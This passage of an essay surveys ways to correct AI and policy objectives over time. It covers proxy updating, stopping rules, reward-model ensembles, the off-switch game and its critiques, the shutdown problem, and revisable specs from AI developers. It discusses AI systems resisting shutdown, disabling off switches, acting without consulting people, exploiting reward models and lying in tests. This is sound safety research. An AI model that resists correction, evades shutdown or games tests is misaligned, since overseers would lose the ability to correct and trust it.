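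In the comments on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Wei Dai gives several reasons to expect poor choices. He thinks most people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make matters worse or not improve them enough. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and they rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. He believes solving these problems would take at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

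That standard seems too high. In the example, people need to choose correctly more than 57% of the time, but they don't need to agree on a method. People have also corrected some large moral errors, such as slavery, without a general theory of reflection. But choosing between two labelled futures is much easier than finding the best uses of a galaxy, and delay alone does not improve anyone's judgement. If Wei Dai is even partly right, helping people to reason well may be worth more than a longer wait.

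### Optionality as another proxy

The number of possible futures is easier to judge than their value, so optionality can itself become a proxy for value. In the formula, an extra option can never do harm because nobody has to choose it, but in reality somebody might. Most people would want to permanently close the options to restore slavery or release an engineered disease. A society that maximised its options would keep both open because they add to the number of possible futures.

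It would also put off every final decision. In the example, a society gets 180 only if it eventually chooses B. If it waits forever, it gets whatever life is worth in the meantime, which might be much less.

It also matters who holds the options. If a dictator can do anything with the future, many possibilities remain open, but nobody else can choose among them. Counting possible futures would not distinguish this from a world in which billions of people share the decision.

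MacAskill's definition of viatopia avoids these problems because it is based on expected value and treats open options as only one possible means to it. By that definition, permanently banning slavery could bring a society closer to viatopia even though it removes an option. But nobody can measure expected long-run value, so anyone trying to build a viatopia would have to rely on signs such as low risk, open debate and divided power, and would need to drop any that stopped being a good guide.

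## Ways of correcting an objective over time

Learning more about what matters is useful only if people can then change the objectives that governments and machines already pursue. The simplest way to change them is to replace the proxy at regular intervals.

### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of partial proxies can lead to the best feasible state, even where any one of them alone would eventually do harm. Their method uses each feature's sensitivity, which is roughly how much true value rises when a little more of the budget goes to that feature. At each interval, the person gives the robot a proxy that covers the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the robot must leave every other feature unchanged.

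In an invented example, a society divides 21 units of resources between health, knowledge and beauty, and true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Square roots rise more slowly as the amounts grow, so a small change in resources always affects true value most when made to the feature that has the fewest.

| Round | Proxy covers | Health | Knowledge | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
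| Start | – | 16 | 4 | 1 | 7.00 |
| 1 | Health and beauty | 8.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.83 |
| 2 | Health and knowledge | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8.5 | 7.92 |
| 3 | Health and beauty | 7.38 | 6.25 | 7.38 | 7.93 |
| Best feasible | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.94 |

Every proxy in the table omits a valuable feature, but true value rises each time because the robot cannot take resources from the omitted feature. As long as any two features differ in sensitivity, moving resources from the less sensitive one to the more sensitive one raises true value, so the process settles only when all the sensitivities are equal.

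The method stops at the best feasible state because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume diminishing returns, which give their landscape a single peak. If the landscape had two peaks, the same method could stop at the lower one.

The analysis also covers a robot that cannot hold the features its proxy omits still but never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from them goes to features in the proxy. If the proxy covers the most sensitive features, true value rises at first, and the person has to update the proxy before the robot moves too far. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in health. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately.

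Neth objects that the full method requires people to measure the things that the proxies were supposed to replace. Any feature might enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how true value responds to each feature, and notice if a feature left out of the proxy changes.

A ranking may be easier to get than a measurement, but it only identifies which features to include in the proxy. A hospital manager may know that the nurses badly need sleep and have plenty of computers without putting a number on either. The proxy in the theorem is true value itself with the other features held fixed, so the manager would also have to know how many computers a given amount of sleep is worth. The result shows that updating a proxy can work in principle, but it does not give governments a method they could follow.

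### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule that requires much less knowledge. People construct the best proxy they can, pursue it until life starts to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not how large it is or what it consists of. In the happiness-and-beauty world, people who started at (3, 3) and stopped after losing one unit of beauty would end with a true value of 6 instead of 4.25. Early stopping in AI training works similarly, but the designers rely on a bound on the proxy's error.

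The rule also guarantees less. It may never lead to the best feasible state, and if a proxy does harm from the start, people end up slightly worse off than before. The rule doesn't allow temporary losses either. The imaginary country in the first section could reach a life worth 90 only through a decade worth 30, and a government that followed this rule would turn back in the first year.

Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, and the central banks that dropped their money targets did something similar. But he acknowledges that it can be very hard to tell whether true value is rising or falling.

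Harm may appear long after its cause. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, had been on sale for about 40 years when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Suppose a policy does 2 points of damage to true value each year, and each year's damage appears 15 years later. When people first notice a decline, stopping the policy won't prevent another 30 points of damage from appearing.

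People may also misjudge the cause. If a good policy adds 3 points a year while an epidemic takes away 5, life gets worse by 2, and a government that blames the policy and ends it will make things worse still. The opposite mistake is more dangerous over the long run. If a bad policy takes away 2 points a year while new technology adds 4, life keeps improving and nobody sees a reason to stop the policy. Rapid economic growth could hide a failing proxy for a very long time.

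Even without delay or confusion about causes, the evidence is noisy. Suppose people judge correctly in 80% of years whether life is improving. If they abandon a proxy after the first bad verdict, they have an 89% chance of dropping a good one within ten years. Waiting for three bad verdicts in a row cuts that chance to about 5%, but a harmful proxy then stays in place for at least three years. That delay may be acceptable for a school league table, but not for a system that could do irreversible damage in a month.

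A rule for correcting an objective fails when harm goes unnoticed. After value capture, people no longer see a decline in anything the proxy omits as a decline. The victims may also be unable to complain, as with farm animals. In such cases people go on believing that things are getting better, so no one notices that the rule has failed.

### Using several proxies at once

Another approach is to follow several proxies and require good results on all of them. For instance, AI developers can train several reward models and judge each answer by its lowest score. Suppose an honest answer gets 6 from all five models, while an answer that exploits a flaw shared by four of them gets 10 from those four and 2 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher average, 8.4 to 6, but the honest one has the higher lowest score, 6 to 2. However, a single model's mistake can block a good answer under this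 method.

Using several proxies works to the extent that they fail in different ways. If each of four measures independently has a 20% chance of missing some harm, all four miss it about once in 600 cases. If they all miss it for the same reason, the chance is still 20%. Four surveys of happiness, for example, would all miss a loss of beauty. Neth makes this point about features that nobody can measure, which every proxy will omit.

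### Why an uncertain agent might accept correction

None of these methods works if the agent pursuing the proxy prevents people from changing the proxy. An AI system that judges everything by its present goal has a reason to prevent such changes, as explained earlier. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown in tests, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

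*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores how to design an agent that has an incentive to remain correctable. Its robot aims to do what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take a planned action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

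- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot does better by deferring, even if it isn't built to obey, because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal. If it treated being switched off as a random accident, like a lightning strike, it would have no reason to allow the shutdown.

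Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is still more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. The limit shrinks as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better only if the judge errs less than |
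|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely than it is to be wrong. A robot that is certain of its proxy expects to gain nothing by deferring to even a perfect judge, and expects to lose if the human might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the same conclusion about an agent that is certain and a human who can make mistakes.

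A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. An agent that is too uncertain about its objective achieves little. They find that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose between, so it may be harder to keep a very capable system correctable without making it much less useful.

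The robot's incentive to accept correction may also fade as it learns about human preferences and grows more confident. This does little harm if what it has learned is right, but if it has grown confident of something false, it will stop accepting correction when it most needs it. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

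### Why it might refuse anyway

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the game's reassuring result depends on implausibly strong assumptions. In his main example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this to 40.5 if Alice's answer is certain to reflect what she wants, because she would refuse in the 10% of cases where she dislikes the hotel.

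That half-point advantage disappears if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, and Rob then does better by booking without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Designers could try to build Rob to ignore these possibilities, but an assistant that could not consider that people might mislead it would be bad at many real tasks.

Rob's refusal would be sensible if its initial beliefs about Alice were reasonable, but nobody can guarantee that they are. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would always let designers correct its objective, so they would not need to write down the right one. If the robot defers only when it starts with suitable beliefs, the designers have to specify those beliefs instead, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard.

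However, whether a robot should defer depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is worth +10, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth −500. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9, and deferring is better unless the human errs more than about a third of the time. When the worst outcome was −10, that limit was 1%. So a confident robot would still consult people about irreversible actions if it recognised how bad the results could be. Neth's own example of a high-stakes case is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that did not realise how much people might mind would go ahead without asking.

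Neth also objects that some agents would not want the information. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. People may want AI systems to pay special attention to the worst case, and such a system can prefer not to learn something that might mislead it. Exact revision also requires too much computation for a realistic system, and it is sometimes rational for an agent to avoid evidence if it knows it might revise its beliefs wrongly.

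Deferring to Alice also requires Rob to give up the option to book after she refuses, as well as learn from her answer. If Rob could hear her answer and then do as it liked, it would have no reason not to listen. An agent can therefore value people's opinions and still not let them decide.

Even a human who never errs may lack information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code that deletes some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version is running. New code crashes the old system. If the assistant always asks before running the code, a human with the old system has to refuse every time, even when the code would have worked. The two can do better if the assistant sometimes runs the code without asking.

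How much these objections matter depends on whether people need a guarantee that an AI will defer to them. Neth accepts that an uncertain agent might defer most of the time, but a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action were irreversible. He also sees no good reason to think refusals would be extremely rare, since people mislead one another about their preferences all the time. He still supports the broad idea of teaching AI systems what people want over time instead of giving them a fixed objective.

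Designers could also try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown, so that its willingness to stop does not depend on its beliefs about people. But *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent their own shutdown, even when this means giving up something else they value. One possible solution is to train agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, and to care only about how well they do in whatever time they have.

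### Laws that people can revise

Lawmakers have long had to plan for correcting their mistakes, and one way is to include a review clause, which requires people to reconsider a rule at a set time but leaves it in force unless they change it. Unlike an expiry date, a review clause doesn't risk losing a good rule each time it comes up for review. But it cannot make people reconsider the rule seriously. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it, and voters said no in 1957, 1977, 1997 and 2017. They may have been satisfied with the constitution, or afraid of what a convention would do to it.

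An amendment procedure allows correction at any time but usually makes it difficult. In the United States, a constitutional amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block one, and the 13 least populous have less than 5% of the country's population.

The procedure for amending the United States constitution can correct a serious mistake. The country banned the sale of alcohol by amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. Smuggling and organised crime had grown quickly, and most voters could see both the harm and its probable cause. Slavery was a far greater wrong, but the country abolished it by amendment only in 1865, at the end of a civil war. The people it harmed most had no vote, and there were enough slave states to block any amendment. A procedure for correcting errors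 is limited by the judgement of the people who control it.

### Revisable documents for AI systems

AI developers now publish long statements of how their models should behave, and they revise these statements as they learn. Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company expected that parts of the document would later look mistaken, and said it intended to keep revising it. It also asked Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight for now, because training might have given the model flawed values without anyone realising. This is close to the reason for accepting correction in the off-switch game.

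OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

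A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that they should report evidence of their own misalignment and say when they disagree with a decision. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. If models followed that rule, tests would better predict how they behave elsewhere.

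The revised Spec also addresses the difference between what people ask for and what they would want after reflection. A model that follows instructions only literally treats them as a perfect proxy for what the person wants, but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Under the Spec, the model should point out what the person may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. For example, it might suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. In the game's terms, the model should defer even when it is fairly confident that it knows better.

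Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but finds the new Spec similar to the old one. He describes it as a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He also regrets that OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious when it retired its style guidance, since he does not consider these matters of style. His complaint shows that a revision can remove something valuable as well as correct a mistake.

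Companies can revise these documents much faster than a country can amend its constitution. This helps while everyone is still learning what works, but a company can make the document worse just as quickly, and may do so for reasons that have little to do with what is good for everyone. In the October 2025 version of its document, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Publication provides some protection because outsiders such as Mowshowitz can compare versions and object to changes, but they have no vote on them.

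### Whether better values carry over to new situations

After rewriting the document, the developer has to train the model on the new version, and the training has to affect how the model behaves in situations missing from the training data. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and is exploring new training methods.

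Suppose a model behaves badly on a test that puts it in fictional dilemmas, for example by lying to avoid shutdown. Its developer could train it directly on similar dilemmas until its score improved. But that would make the test a target, and the score alone would not show whether the model's values had changed or it had only learned to pass.

Separate audits would be a better check if they used situations unlike those in training. The developer could also train the model less directly, for example by having it advise people who face ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself, so a better score on the original test would then be some evidence that the model had generalised from its training.

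The choice of training examples matters too. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because several considerations support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases. A model could learn to answer them correctly for reasons that would lead to the wrong answer when the considerations conflict. A revised model might then behave well in every case developers check but still follow the old objective elsewhere.
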